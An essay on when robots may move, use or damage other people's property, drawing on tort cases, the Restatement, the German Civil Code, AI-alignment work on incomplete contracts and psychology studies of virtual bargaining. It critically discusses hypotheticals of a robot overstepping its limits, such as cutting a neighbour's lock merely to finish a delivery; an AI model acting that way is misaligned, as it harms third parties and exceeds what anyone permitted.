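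Often the robot's only evidence that it has permission will be someone's word. In *Wilson v New Brighton Panelbeaters*, a New Zealand case, a hoaxer arranged for a towing company to take a car while its owner was out, and the company handed the car over for a $40 fee. According to UBC Wiki, the court held the company liable for trespass and conversion, even though it didn't know about the hoax. A partygoer who tells a robot "that's my bag, bring it out to the taxi" makes much the same request. The robot need not suspect every guest, but it should require better evidence before taking a bag out of the house than before moving it off a chair.

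A building manager may have authority over a corridor, depending on the lease. In the Canadian case *Robertson v. Stang*, the defendants moved a woman's belongings into a storage unit to eliminate a fire hazard and measure her apartment. The court found no conversion, partly because they had sent her notices and she still had access to her things. If a manager ordered variant B, giving the neighbour a warning and a key to the basement would greatly weaken a claim for conversion, though the neighbour might still have a claim for trespass.

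### Helping an owner who has not asked

Sometimes a robot has no permission to move something, but moving it could help the owner. For example, a robot might carry a neighbour's bicycle to the dry basement because water is coming through the corridor ceiling.

Under English law, someone who moves another person's property as a favour can be liable. According to LawTeacher's summary of *Kirk v Gregory* (1876), a woman moved a dead man's rings from one room of his house to another, and the court held her liable for nominal damages. The usual textbook account adds that she was his sister-in-law and moved the jewellery to keep it safe, but it then disappeared. She was liable despite her good intentions because nobody had shown that the move was reasonably necessary. On that account, a robot would need evidence of a real danger to the bicycle. A leaking ceiling would probably be enough, but a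 general belief that bicycles are safer in basements would not.

A passage in Midpage's *Perkins v. Ladd*, an American case, lists things that people may do with a dead person's property without becoming liable as executor, including locking up goods to preserve them and feeding the cattle. It calls them "necessary acts of kindness and of charity". The passage is more approving than *Kirk* but does not contradict it, because liability as executor is a separate question from trespass.

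Someone who helps without the owner's permission may also go unpaid. In *Surrey Breakdown v Knight* (1998), a garage pulled a car out of a pond at 4.35 a.m. Mitchell, then a law lecturer at King's College London, reports that the judge apparently accepted that people who intervene out of necessity might recover payment. The garage lost its claim for payment because it had not needed to act without the owner's authority.

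Sections 677 to 687 of the German Civil Code set out fuller rules for people who look after someone else's affairs without instructions. The helper must act as the owner's interests require, with regard to her actual or presumed wishes. The helper must tell her as soon as practicable and wait for her decision, unless delay would be dangerous. If the intervention served her interests and matched her wishes, the helper can claim expenses. A helper who should have realised that she would object is liable for the resulting damage, even if the work was careful. A helper who acts to save her from imminent danger is liable only for intentional wrongdoing and gross negligence.

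These rules would make a decent specification for a robot. If water is pouring onto the neighbour's bicycle, the robot should move the bicycle and message her. If a damp patch is spreading slowly, it should message her and wait. The code also deals sensibly with some mistakes about ownership. If a helper knows that a coat is someone else's but is wrong about whose, the rules still apply between him and the real owner. They don't apply if he thinks the coat is his own, because he was never acting for anyone else.

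None of this supports assuming permission in cases A or B, where the robot moves the bicycle for its principal's convenience. Even when a robot would be doing owners a real favour, whether they welcome unrequested help is partly a question for experiments.

### Consent as something to design for

Sarathy and colleagues want robot designers to treat consent as a design concept and not only as a legal defence. They criticize research on human-robot interaction for mostly studying fairly direct cues between one person and one robot. Such studies have found that people generally prefer a robot to approach from the front, but someone about to be hit by a car would presumably be glad if a robot came from behind and pushed her out of the way.

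One proposal is that a robot should keep track of who owns things and who has them, what its own role allows, and which cues grant or refuse permission. This could be done with rules that link cues to acts, such as a rule that a waiter may take a plate once the diner pushes it aside. An objection should be able to interrupt even automatic behaviour such as steering round obstacles.

Their scheme accepts silent acquiescence and presumed consent, where the robot knows that the owner has not agreed but reasonably believes that she would if asked. They note that the law requires a justification for relying on presumed consent, such as the contact being minor and customary, and they leave open whether a robot should ever rely on it. The article sets out a research agenda and does not test a robot built this way.

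### The unwritten terms of an order

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compare an instruction to a contract. A complete contract would specify what to do in every contingency, but such contracts become complex and strange, according to a summary of their argument in *Learning from Learning Machines* (2020). Real contracts leave gaps, which law and social norms help to fill.

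Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give the example of a robot rewarded for carrying boxes across a room. The robot knocks over a vase in its path because its reward does not cover vases. A human worker given the same instruction would walk round the vase because she understands the job to include unwritten terms. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield want researchers to build AI that can connect an instruction to outside norms as people do.

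On this view, an instruction includes unwritten terms. "Bring the groceries to my door" includes "without damaging the neighbour's bicycle". This addresses the problem of a robot that follows orders too literally well. The unwritten terms can also settle what the robot may do with its principal's own things. For example, "clear the table" plainly permits it to carry the principal's plates.

But neither an unwritten term nor an express order from the resident can give the robot permission to handle the neighbour's bicycle. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield count other people affected by an AI's behaviour among those whose values matter, so their approach can require a robot to respect the neighbour's interests. Permission to handle her bicycle still has to come from her, from custom, or from someone entitled to speak for her.

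### When nobody noticed

Both proposals need information about what people accept, but a lack of objections may show only that nobody noticed the robot. A diner who sees a waiter reach for a plate can object, whereas a household asleep at three in the morning cannot object to a robot tidying. Even someone in the same room may not know what the robot is about to do, or may have stopped paying attention to it weeks ago. A reasonable person would not interpret such silence as apparent consent, because people who have not noticed the robot do not mean anything by their silence.

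The objection doesn't affect most of what Sarathy and colleagues propose, because a spoken yes or a plate pushed towards the waiter is still good evidence of permission. Silent acquiescence needs more support. The robot could stop short of the bicycle, announce what it is about to do, and wait. If the neighbour opens her door, looks at the robot and the bicycle, and goes back inside without speaking, her silence is some evidence that she consents. If the door stays shut, the robot has learned only that nobody answered. It then has to rely on custom, find another way past, or keep waiting, and how long it should wait depends on what is at stake.

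Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield see the difficulty in how the robot learns the outside norms. A robot that inferred them from complaints might conclude, after two hundred nights without one, that the neighbours do not mind it moving their things, when none of them knew. The acts that were hardest to detect would draw the fewest complaints. For example, a robot that always put the bicycle back exactly where it stood would remove the one clue that might have prompted an objection.

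If the robot sent the neighbour a short message after each move, her silence would be better evidence of permission, because she would have been told about the move. It would still be weak evidence. Sarathy and colleagues describe a taxi passenger who says nothing while the driver goes through a part of town that she associates with a past trauma. Similarly, a neighbour who gets her fourth message about the bicycle may keep quiet because she sees no point in arguing with a robot.

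## When does an emergency justify interference, and how much harm may it do?

How long a robot should wait for the neighbour to answer depends on what will happen while it waits. In variant D, where someone has collapsed further along the corridor, there may be no time to find out whether the neighbour agrees. Necessity is the privilege to interfere with property to prevent a greater harm. Unlike consent, it can apply even when the owner says no.

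### The conditions of the privilege

The American rule for movable things is § 263 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, which Sussmann reprints in full in *The Defence of Private Necessity and the Problem of Compensation*. It permits what would otherwise be trespass to a chattel or conversion if the act is reasonable and necessary to protect a person or their property from serious harm, or if the actor reasonably believes that it is. The protected person may be the actor, the chattel's owner or a stranger.

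The threatened harm must be serious and imminent. The first Restatement, of 1934, limited the privilege to preventing death or serious bodily harm, and the 1965 version added serious harm to property. Christie (2006), in *The Unwarranted Conclusions Drawn From Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation Co*, thinks this addition was a mistake. According to Sussmann, English courts require the danger to be real and imminent at the time. Moving property to reach a person lying motionless on the floor meets both requirements, but moving it to serve a resident dinner by eight meets neither.

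The privilege to interfere with someone else's property lasts only as long as the danger. *Private and Public Necessity and the Violation of Property Rights* (Cohan, 2007) describes *Currie v. Silvernale*, in which a Minnesota mill owner built an embankment on someone else's land to stop the water from cutting a new channel and ruining his dam. The court accepted that an emergency could justify the first entry, but it treated his repeated visits to make repairs as trespass and ordered him to stop. Similarly, a robot that cuts a bicycle's lock to reach a casualty has no privilege to push the bicycle aside the next day, when the emergency is over.

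The actor's belief that there is an emergency must be reasonable, but it need not be correct. If the person on the floor turns out to be a plumber looking under a radiator, the robot's principal may still be able to rely on necessity. By contrast, a reasonable mistake about who owns a coat gives no protection. The law has good reason to be more forgiving in emergencies, because rescuers who had to be right would often hesitate too long.

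Cutting the lock must also be necessary, which means that no less harmful method would do. Three of the cases that Cohan collects concern blocked routes and come fairly close to the bicycle:

- In *Campbell v. Race* (1851), snowdrifts blocked a Massachusetts road and a traveller crossed the adjoining fields. The court excused him, but said that he should have taken another route if there had been one.
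- In *Philiber v. Matson* (1850), two rafts became entangled on a crowded Pennsylvania river, and one man cut away part of the other's raft to free his own. He was entitled to do so if he had no other way out and cut no more than he needed to.
- In *McKeesport Sawmill v. Pennsylvania Co.* (1903), ice had wedged a drifting coal barge against a railway bridge. The railway company asked the owner to remove it, tried other methods for several days, and finally cut it to pieces.

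The court in *McKeesport* required the company to avoid reckless or unnecessary destruction but not to find the least harmful method. But the barge was adrift, and its owner had done nothing about it. A neighbour who locks her bicycle to a rail and goes to bed hasn't abandoned it, so a court would probably hold the robot's principal to the stricter standard of the raft case.

In variant D, the robot might be able to lift the bicycle as far as its lock allows and squeeze past, or the neighbour might wake up and bring the key. The robot doesn't have to try these one after another while somebody lies on the floor. It can call an ambulance and shout for the key on its way to fetch the bolt cutters. If it does cut, it should cut the lock, not the frame.

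The last condition is proportionality. The harm to the owner has to be reasonable in relation to the harm prevented, and legal systems disagree about what that requires.

Two further limits can defeat a claim of necessity that meets all these conditions. Under § 263, the privilege does not apply if the actor knows that the person he is trying to help does not want him to act. If the woman on the floor calls out that she is only looking for an earring, the robot should put the bolt cutters down. UBC Wiki's *Necessity* lists conditions proposed by the legal scholar Graham Virgo, including that the defendant's own negligence did not create the emergency. If the robot had just mopped the corridor and left it dangerously wet, its principal might not be able to plead necessity, but the robot should still get past the bicycle to help her.

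English and Canadian law are less settled than the Restatement suggests. UBC Wiki describes two competing views of necessity when someone trespasses to protect particular people. One is that necessity permits the trespass, but the actor must pay for the damage. The other is that necessity is no defence and only prevents the owner from getting a court order in advance to stop the act. A robot would have reason to cut the lock in variant D on either view.

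### Private and public necessity

Section 263 covers private necessity, which protects particular people or their property. Section 262 covers public necessity and permits the same kinds of interference to avoid a public disaster. The standard example is pulling down a house to stop a fire from spreading through a town. Sussmann repeats a story that a Pennsylvania chief justice told in 1788, that the Lord Mayor of London failed to halt the Great Fire of 1666 because he feared liability for trespass if he tore down the wooden houses in its path. Other cases concern mad dogs and the wallpaper of smallpox patients.

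Private individuals as well as officials can rely on public necessity, according to Cohan. Variant D is a case of private necessity because one person is in danger. If gas were leaking through the building and the bicycle blocked the shut-off valve, a claim of public necessity would be plausible, although no fixed number of endangered people makes a disaster public. The distinction mostly affects who pays afterwards, since American law usually requires compensation from someone who acts out of private necessity but not from someone who acts out of public necessity. When a robot is deciding whether to cut, the number of people in danger and how badly they could be hurt matter more.

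A separate rule, § 197, covers entering land and buildings, as a robot would have to do if the person had collapsed behind a locked door. Its official comments allow breaking into a home, but require a stronger reason than for other premises. In one of their examples, it may be reasonable to break a fence to rescue a dog drowning in a neighbour's pond, but not to break into the neighbour's house to free the same dog from temporary confinement.

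### Ploof v. Putnam

The leading American case on necessity began on 13 November 1904, when a violent storm caught Sylvester Ploof sailing a loaded sloop on Lake Champlain with his wife and two children. He tied the sloop to a dock on Henry Putnam's island. Putnam's servant, who was in charge of the island, untied the sloop. The storm drove it ashore, destroying it and injuring the family.

Putnam argued that Ploof had no legal claim even if all of this was true. Munson (1908), in *Sylvester A. Ploof v. Henry W. Putnam*, gave the Vermont Supreme Court's answer. He began with minor intrusions that courts had long excused, such as a traveller stepping round a blocked highway or somebody entering land to save goods from a fire. He added that the doctrine applied "with special force to the preservation of human life" and cited *Mouse's Case*, decided in England three centuries earlier. In that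 case, a storm threatened to sink a barge carrying 47 passengers, and one of them threw another's casket overboard to lighten the load. The English court held that the passenger had acted lawfully.

Putnam also objected that Ploof had not ruled out tying up just as safely to something natural, such as a tree. Munson left this question of less harmful means for the evidence at trial. A jury then found for Ploof, and the Vermont Supreme Court affirmed the judgment in *Sylvester A. Ploof v. Henry Putnam* (1910).

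The decision protects people who use someone else's property in an emergency by restricting how the owner may respond. Necessity entitled Ploof to use the dock, so Putnam's servant committed a wrong by casting him off. Lewis & Clark Law School's *Necessity*, a short summary for students, states the general rule that an owner may not expel or repel someone acting from necessity, and is liable for the injuries if he does. In *Rossi v. Del Duca*, a 1962 Massachusetts case that Cohan describes, a girl running from a dog cut across a field behind a stranger's house, where the stranger's own dog attacked her. The state's dog-bite law excluded trespassers, but she could still recover damages because necessity had given her a right to be there.

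### When a robot is guarding the property

Putnam's servant looked after a place and kept strangers off it, a job that many people will want to give a robot. Suppose a child is hanging from a balcony, and a neighbour tries to break into the principal's shed to get a ladder. A robot that bars the door is doing what Putnam's servant did, and its principal could be liable as Putnam was. The same applies if the robot is holding bolt cutters that the neighbour needs and refuses to hand them over.

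Christie doubts that the rule goes this far. He discusses an example by the philosopher Jules Coleman, in which Hal, a diabetic who has lost his insulin, takes some from the home of another diabetic, Carla, while she is out. Christie asks what happens if she comes back and refuses to let him take it. He believes she may use reasonable force to keep her insulin, and that Hal would be guilty of assault and theft if he took it from her. He is equally sceptical of an illustration in § 263 itself, which allows an injured person to use a bystander's scarf as a tourniquet over the bystander's objection.

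Courts have seldom had to decide whether an emergency justifies pulling a scarf from somebody's neck. *Ploof* and *Rossi* both count against Christie's view, but they concern a dock and a field, and taking a scarf that someone is wearing is more likely to start a fight than using either of those.

The dispute matters less for a robot than for Carla, who has her own body and health to protect. If a robot gives a ladder to someone who is lying about an emergency, its principal loses a ladder, whereas refusing someone who is telling the truth may let a child die. Thieves would no doubt learn to shout that somebody was dying, but the robot could record who took the ladder and alert its principal at once. Insulin is a harder case, because if Hal is about to take Carla's whole supply, her life is in danger too, and a robot looking after her medicine would have a reason to keep it.

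### Four tests of proportionality

The Restatement requires only that the act be reasonable. Its comments add that someone whose chattel has little value "may not be privileged" to destroy a far more valuable one to save it. That rules out burning a piano to save a stool, but the comments give no ratio for closer cases. Commentators have tried to be more exact. Sussmann writes that the threatened harm must be substantially equal to or greater than the harm done. Virgo proposes a slightly stricter test, which requires the harm done to be less than the harm threatened.

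The German Civil Code (BGB) has two tests. Under § 904, an owner may not forbid an interference that is necessary to avert a present danger if the threatened damage is disproportionately great compared with the damage to the owner. Christie reports a German commentator's view that § 904 would not allow someone to seize another person's raincoat to save his own suede coat from a sudden downpour. The suede coat might well cost ten times as much, but comparing prices leaves out who should bear the risk of rain. Perhaps the raincoat's owner should not have to get wet because somebody else wore suede on a cloudy day.

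Section 228 applies when the danger comes from the thing itself. It allows a person to damage or destroy that thing if doing so is necessary to avert the danger and the damage is "not out of proportion to the danger" (translation published by Germany's Federal Ministry of Justice). According to teaching notes from Universität Tübingen (2025), the damage may exceed the harm it prevents, but not disproportionately.

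Sections 228 and 904 can lead to opposite results for the same bicycle. Suppose the battery of the neighbour's $3,000 electric bicycle starts to smoke, and a fire would do $2,000 of damage to the corridor. Under § 228, the robot may drag the bicycle outside even if that wrecks it. But if the fire started somewhere else, § 904 would not let the robot smother it with the bicycle, because the damage to the bicycle would exceed the damage prevented. In variant D, the bicycle is in the way but did not cause the collapse, so § 904 probably applies, and breaking a lock to save a life easily satisfies it.

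The fourth test comes from criminal law, which matters because cutting somebody's lock can be a crime as well as a tort. Section 3.02 of the Model Penal Code, the American Law Institute's template for state legislatures, sets out a "choice of evils" defence. It justifies conduct that would normally be an offence if the actor believes the conduct is necessary to avoid a harm, and if that harm is greater than the one the offence is meant to prevent. Unlike § 904, it does not require the harm avoided to be much greater. A number of states have adopted a version of this defence.

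Judges have been reluctant to weigh lives against property. In *Southport v. Esso*, an English case from the 1950s, a tanker with failed steering ran into danger in heavy weather, and the master discharged more than 400 tons of oil to lighten it. The oil fouled several miles of shore. The trial judge, Patrick Devlin, held that saving lives belongs to "a different scale of values" from protecting property. He was much less sure about damaging one person's property to save another's. According to Cohan, he doubted whether a court could be asked to accept £5,000 of damage to a stranger because it saved property worth £10,000.

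### Sacrificing one person's property for another's

Christie goes further than Devlin. He argues that no private person has a general privilege to destroy an innocent person's property merely to save their own, even if they are willing to pay. He accepts, however, that people may destroy property to save life.

Part of his argument is that, according to the Restatement's own notes, there is "scarcely any authority" for § 263 and it rests largely on an analogy with the rule for entering land. Several of the cases cited for the land rule count against it. In one, the Louisiana Supreme Court said that favouring whoever had the more valuable property would lead to great injustice, and that a fair comparison must also consider which party could better afford the loss.

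Christie also objects in principle. Governments can take property for public purposes if they pay for it, a power called eminent domain, and he sees no reason to give private individuals the same power over their neighbours. Compensation isn't always enough either, because some things are irreplaceable. He imagines one person with a Van Gogh and another with a Bible that has been in the family for 350 years. If water were coming through the wall, the first might want to stuff the Bible into the crack to protect the painting. In a rainstorm, the second might want to wrap the Bible in the canvas. If each owner could reasonably claim that their own possession mattered more, the privilege would go to whoever took the other's first.

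Robots would make that problem more common. If a burst pipe flooded a landing, the robots from two flats could each take the other household's rugs to keep the water out of their own principal's flat. Each would rely on its own principal's idea of what was valuable.

There are still good reasons for the Restatement's wider rule. Without it, the owner of a cheap fence could lawfully stop somebody from breaking it to save a herd of cattle, and there might be no time to bargain. Sussmann gives the example of A, who does $5,000 of damage to B's property in an emergency to save $15,000 of his own. Sussmann assumes that A may do this and argues only that A should pay. If A pays, and B's property was ordinary and replaceable, B is about as well off as before and A has avoided a much larger loss.

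The cases are also less one-sided than Christie suggests. In *Cope v. Sharpe* (1912), which Sussmann cites, the English Court of Appeal held that a man was justified in burning heather on someone else's land to stop a fire from reaching land where his employer had shooting rights. In *Currie*, the Minnesota court was willing to excuse an emergency entry to save a dam's water supply, though the work also protected the landowner's soil from erosion.

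Christie himself allows some exceptions. People may protect their property from a thing that threatens it, such as an out-of-control ship or vehicle. This exception resembles the German § 228. He also cites a North Dakota case in which a man lit a backfire to stop a prairie fire and burned someone else's property. The man was not liable for negligence, and the main fire would have reached that property anyway.

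Christie's objection is strongest for things that money cannot replace, which a robot is poorly equipped to recognise. It can estimate a rug's price but cannot see that the rug came from the owner's grandmother. The wider rule is more convincing when the item is obviously cheap and mass-produced and the threatened loss is many times larger. A robot that put a neighbour's empty plastic bucket under a leak to save its principal's piano would be hard to criticise, though on Christie's view the neighbour could still refuse to let it use the bucket.

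### Why finishing a task is not a necessity

The privilege requires the act to be necessary to prevent serious harm. A machine that plans its actions can confuse this with being necessary to complete its task. In variant C, cutting the lock may be necessary to deliver the groceries on time, because the plan fails without it, but the same is true of clearing almost any obstacle, and a late delivery is rarely a serious harm to anyone. Sussmann quotes the legal scholar Glanville Williams's warning that the language of necessity disguises a choice between values. A planner that marked a step as "required" would be making that choice without comparing the delivery with the neighbour's lock.

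Neither an urgent order from the principal nor a penalty for lateness changes this. Courts have refused to treat even severe economic need as an excuse for taking property. Christie mentions *State v. Moe*, in which members of a crowd took groceries during the Great Depression and tried to plead economic necessity, but the Washington court upheld their convictions. A delivery schedule is a weaker excuse than hunger, so a company can hardly rely on it.

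The travellers' cases are the best argument on the other side. The man in *Campbell* was not saving anyone's life when he crossed the snowy fields. The court thought ordinary business would suffer if people could not get round a blocked road, and it described occasional crossings as a burden that all property in a civilised community has to bear. At most, *Campbell* gives some support to variant A, where the robot shifts the bicycle and puts it back. The privilege belongs to travellers on a public highway, and a corridor in a block of flats is not usually one. The traveller also did no unnecessary damage, whereas variant C involves cutting a lock.

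If the shopping bag contains insulin for a resident whose blood sugar is dangerously high, that danger can justify cutting the lock. The same justification would apply if nobody had ordered the insulin and the robot had only learned that the resident needed it. A delivery robot therefore needs to know what depends on the delivery, and "bring this upstairs quickly" does not include that information.

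The robot could also cause its own emergencies. Suppose it sets out with a nearly empty battery and will shut down halfway along the corridor, blocking the fire exit, unless it gets past the bicycle. That may be a good reason to move the bicycle, but Virgo's condition about negligence would probably defeat the principal's defence, because somebody could have charged the robot first.

### Can a machine exercise the privilege?

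People have long exercised the privilege through others. The man who burned the heather in *Cope* was protecting his employer's shooting rights. In *Ploof*, the plaintiff alleged that Putnam had untied the sloop "by his servant", and Munson treated this as Putnam's own act, carried out through the servant. A principal whose robot cuts a lock could similarly argue that cutting it was the principal's own act, carried out through the robot.

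In *Miller v. Fandrye*, one of the older cases cited in Munson's opinion, a man used a little dog to chase trespassing sheep off his land. The dog followed them into the next field, and the sheep's owner sued. The court found no trespass, because the man had done his best to call the dog back and a dog by its nature cannot be withdrawn in an instant. The ruling is only partly encouraging for robot makers because, unlike the man with the dog, they decide how quickly their machine will stop when told to.

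Unlike a dog or a boat hook, a robot has to decide whether there is an emergency. Section 263 covers an act that is necessary and an act that somebody reasonably believes to be necessary. If the person in variant D has collapsed and the other conditions hold, actual necessity should be enough, and it should not matter whether a robot can believe anything. The plumber under the radiator is a harder case because the principal has to rely on a reasonable belief, but may have been asleep and had no belief about the situation.

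A remote operator who looked through the robot's camera and told it to cut would hold that belief. Without an operator, the principal might rely on the manufacturer, which had tested the robot's fall detector and had good reason to think its alarms were usually right. A court might not accept that belief, because it concerns alarms in general and was formed months before this incident. The problem is worse under Lewis & Clark Law School's summary, which requires the actor to have actually held the belief and makes no exception for acts that turn out to have been necessary. If a human can check the camera feed within a few seconds, the robot should ask for that while it fetches its tools.

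### Variants C and D in numbers

A simple inequality shows how the conditions interact. As an illustration, suppose a robot may interfere only if

p × H > k × (D + S)

p is the probability that serious harm will occur if the robot does not interfere and that interfering would prevent it. H is the size of that harm in money. D is the cost of repairing or replacing the owner's things and is unrelated to variant D. S is the owner's loss that has no market price, such as worry or lost sentimental value. The factor k is greater than 1, so the expected benefit must exceed the owner's loss by some margin.

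Suppose the lock costs $80. Cutting it leaves an $800 bicycle unsecured, with perhaps a 5% chance that someone steals it. That adds an expected loss of $40, so D is $120. If the neighbour's fright and wasted morning come to $80, her total loss is $200.

The law sets no value for k, but its tests of proportionality differ roughly along this scale. Section 3.02 of the Model Penal Code is like setting k at 1, § 904 requires a value well above 1, and § 228 allows one below 1. The Restatement's "reasonable" could mean almost any of these. The calculation here uses a k of 2.5. That value would allow A to do $5,000 of damage to save $15,000, as in Sussmann's example, but not £5,000 of damage to save £10,000, the case that troubled Devlin. The robot may then cut the lock only if the expected benefit is more than $500.

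In variant C, suppose the delay is certain and avoiding it would save the resident $50 in melted food and annoyance. That benefit is not enough to justify cutting the lock even if k is 1. If the bag held $300 worth of fresh fish that would spoil, the benefit would exceed the neighbour's $200 loss but still fall short of $500. A low enough k would let the robot cut the lock for the fish, even though spoiled fish is hardly a serious harm and the robot might have saved it by knocking on the neighbour's door. The inequality therefore works only alongside the other conditions of the privilege.

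In variant D, suppose H is $1,000,000, a low figure for a human life. The result then depends on p:

| What the robot knows | p | p × H | More than $500? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone is lying on the floor and does not respond to shouting | 0.2 | $200,000 | Yes |
| There was a heavy thud round the corner, then silence | 0.005 | $5,000 | Yes |
| There was a thud, then laughter | 0.0002 | $200 | No |
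| Someone is lying on the floor, and a paramedic is already treating them | 0.0001 | $100 | No |

The break-even probability is 0.0005, or one in 2,000. In the last row, the person may be very ill, but the robot would barely help them by getting through, so it has no reason to cut the lock.

Variant D can also fail at much higher probabilities if the injury is milder. Suppose the person is sitting up with a twisted ankle, and the worst likely result of waiting five minutes for the key is $5,000 of further harm. The probability of that harm would then have to be above 10% to justify acting immediately. If it is 2%, the expected benefit of acting immediately is $100, and the robot should wait.

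The thud followed by silence shows a weakness in the inequality. At a probability of 0.005, the robot would cut about 200 locks for every person it helped. A one-in-200 chance hardly supports a reasonable belief that cutting is necessary, especially if the robot could learn more by calling out. Ruling out this case by raising k would mean raising it to at least 25, which would also forbid doing $5,000 of damage to save property worth $100,000. It would be better to set a separate minimum for p and require the robot to make any quick check first.

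Putting a price on life causes the opposite problem. Suppose the robot is certain to save a dying person, but can reach them only by going through a painting worth $500,000. With k at 2.5, the benefit would have to exceed $1,250,000, so the robot would spare the painting and let the person die. Devlin would have rejected that, and so would Christie, who argues that a pilot making an emergency landing should give no thought to the value of the flower beds below. A much larger H would prevent this, but it would also make the robot act on even fainter thuds. When the danger to life is clear, the robot should consider the cost of the property only when choosing between equally quick and safe ways to reach the person.

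## What do people accept, and is the owner's likely agreement enough?

The inequality for variants C and D requires a figure for how far the benefit must exceed the owner's loss, and the law does not supply one. Psychologists have asked people when it is acceptable to damage, use or mend someone else's property without permission. Some think people answer by virtual bargaining, judging an act by whether the people affected would have agreed to it if they could have negotiated. If they do, and if this is a good way to judge, a robot that cannot reach the neighbour could act on its best estimate of what she would have agreed to.

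### A stranger's offer

In *When rules are over-ruled*, Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2024) tested the idea with an odd story, so that nobody would have a ready-made answer. A rich stranger offers a man named Hank money to do something to his neighbour's property.

The first study had 360 online participants in six groups of 60. In five groups, the stranger offered Hank $100, $1,000, $10,000, $100,000 or $1 million. In the sixth, he threatened to kill Hank's son if Hank refused. All participants answered yes or no to whether each of the same ten acts would be morally acceptable. Four involved blue paint, on the neighbour's mailbox, the outside of his front door, the inside of the door, or the whole house. The others were cutting down a tree, breaking all the windows, spilling bleach on the lawn, smearing dog mess on the front steps, painting over a mural by the neighbour's daughter,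 and demolishing the house.

Another 100 people named the smallest sum for which Hank would let the stranger do each of these things to his own property. Their answers varied widely. One owner might welcome a freshly painted mailbox, while another might want far more money because his grandfather made his mailbox by hand. For each act, Levine and colleagues used the 90th percentile of these sums, which would satisfy about nine in ten owners. They chose this high figure because they assumed that people judging Hank would want to be confident that his neighbour would accept.

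If people simply applied the rule against interfering with other people's property, neither the offer nor the damage would change their answers. If they applied a softer version of the rule, they would condemn worse damage more strongly, whatever the offer. If they were imagining a bargain, both the offer and the damage should matter, because a larger offer leaves more money to compensate the neighbour and worse damage uses up more of it.

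In a regression that left out the threat to Hank's son, the log odds of approval rose with the logarithm of the offer (β = 0.136) and fell with the logarithm of the compensation demanded (β = −0.212). Assuming natural logarithms, a tenfold increase in the offer multiplied the odds of approval by about 1.4, and a tenfold increase in the compensation demanded cut them by about 40%.

Nearly 60% of participants rejected every act they judged, and approval of an act done for money rarely passed 50%. *When to Make Exceptions* (Jin, Levine and colleagues, 2022) reports that only 3% accepted breaking the neighbour's windows for $100, while 87% accepted painting over the mural to save Hank's son. When the analysis excluded strict rule-followers, leaving 123 participants, the coefficient for the offer fell to 0.073 and the coefficient for compensation strengthened to −0.359. The people who were willing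 to make exceptions responded much more to the neighbour's loss than to the size of the offer.

A robot that altered a neighbour's property whenever the financial gain was large enough would offend most of the people in this study. They were much more willing to make an exception when a life was at stake, which is also when the privilege of necessity is strongest.

### How much Hank should pay his neighbour

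The acceptability judgments alone cannot show that anyone was imagining a bargain. People would also weigh the stranger's money against the damage if they wanted to maximise total welfare, or if they thought Hank should care about his neighbour up to a point. To separate these explanations, participants were also asked how much money, if any, Hank should give his neighbour after doing what the stranger asked.

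If only total welfare matters, it makes no difference who keeps the money, so no particular payment should stand out. But if an extra dollar is worth less to a richer person, maximising welfare would have Hank and his similarly wealthy neighbour split the money equally, almost regardless of the damage. If Hank simply cares about his neighbour, the payment should rise with the damage, with no reason to expect an equal split. Bargaining could produce either result. Hank might propose to cover the repairs and keep the rest, or the neighbour might hold out for half, since Hank could not go ahead without his agreement. If the damage exceeded the offer, the neighbour should get all the money.

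The answers fitted the bargain best. Many participants chose an even split for every kind of damage and every offer. Another cluster gave the neighbour the whole sum, mostly when it was too small to cover the damage. Levine and colleagues then set both clusters aside. Among the remaining answers, the typical payment rose with the compensation demanded when the offer was $10,000 or more. The two were almost unrelated for offers of $100 and $1,000, which seldom covered the damage.

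One weakness is that everybody answered the payment question, including the majority who thought Hank should have turned the stranger away. When those people said Hank owed half the money, they may have meant that a wrongdoer should not keep his profits, rather than that the two men would have made a deal.

Another possible explanation for the pattern is that some participants maximised welfare and others thought Hank should care about his neighbour. In Study 2, Hank therefore has to pick a stranger's house from the phone book and paint it blue for $1 million. He picks Steve's house but cannot contact him in time. That morning, Hank read that painters had mistakenly repainted the house of another stranger, Carol. A welfare-maximiser should tell Hank to take the money and give it to charity, where it would do more good. Somebody who thinks Hank should care about strangers has no reason to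 favour Steve over Carol, since both came home to a house of the wrong colour.

After exclusions, 163 people chose the most morally acceptable option:

| What Hank should do | Share of participants |
|---|---|
| Accept and give some of the money to Steve only | 42.3% |
| Refuse the offer | 41.7% |
| Accept and give some to both Steve and Carol | about 10% |
| Accept and keep everything | 3.7% |
| Accept and donate the money to charity | 1.8% |
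| Accept and give some to Carol only | 0% |

Hardly anyone chose charity, and far more people chose Steve than Carol. People evidently thought that Hank owed something to the person whose house he had used. That fits an imagined bargain, but it also fits the simpler idea that people should pay for what they do to others. Levine and colleagues concede that Hank might be paying to head off Steve's anger. A large group still wanted Hank to refuse.

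### What changes when the owner is known

The last two studies tested whether people imagine bargaining with a typical, sensible owner or with the actual one. Hank's neighbour is on holiday and can't be reached for a week, and the stranger will pay $1 million to have the neighbour's house painted blue today. Half the participants read that the neighbour was very reasonable and would probably agree, especially if it left him better off. The others read that he was very unreasonable, "incredibly protective of his house", and would probably refuse even if he thought he would gain.

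In Study 3a, with 145 people after exclusions, more participants told Hank to accept and share the money when the neighbour was reasonable, but the difference narrowly missed significance (p = 0.055). Study 3b repeated the experiment with 582 people, and the difference was clear (χ² = 60.7). If the two groups were about equal in size, that implies a gap of very roughly 30 percentage points.

This is the most useful finding for a robot. People gave weight to whether the neighbour would say yes, even when they thought a no would be foolish. They were not just considering whether he would end up better off, since he stood to gain as much money in either version. The test can't fully separate his likely answer from the harm to him, because a man who is protective of his house also suffers more when somebody paints it. On either reading, if the owner of the bicycle has taped a note to the saddle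 asking people to leave it alone, the robot should not reason that most cyclists wouldn't mind.

### Destroying one thing to save five

In the Hank stories, the person who damages the property does it for money or to save his son. In an emergency such as a burst pipe, a robot may have to damage one person's things to save other people's. Millar, Starmans and colleagues (2016) studied such choices in *It's personal*, following a 2014 experiment about tapestries. Participants in the 2014 experiment were less willing to accept destroying one valuable tapestry to save five others when destroying it was the means of saving them than when it was a side effect. They found it perfectly acceptable for someone to sacrifice their own tapestry, even though it was unique. They apparently objected more to the use of somebody else's property than to the loss of a fine object.

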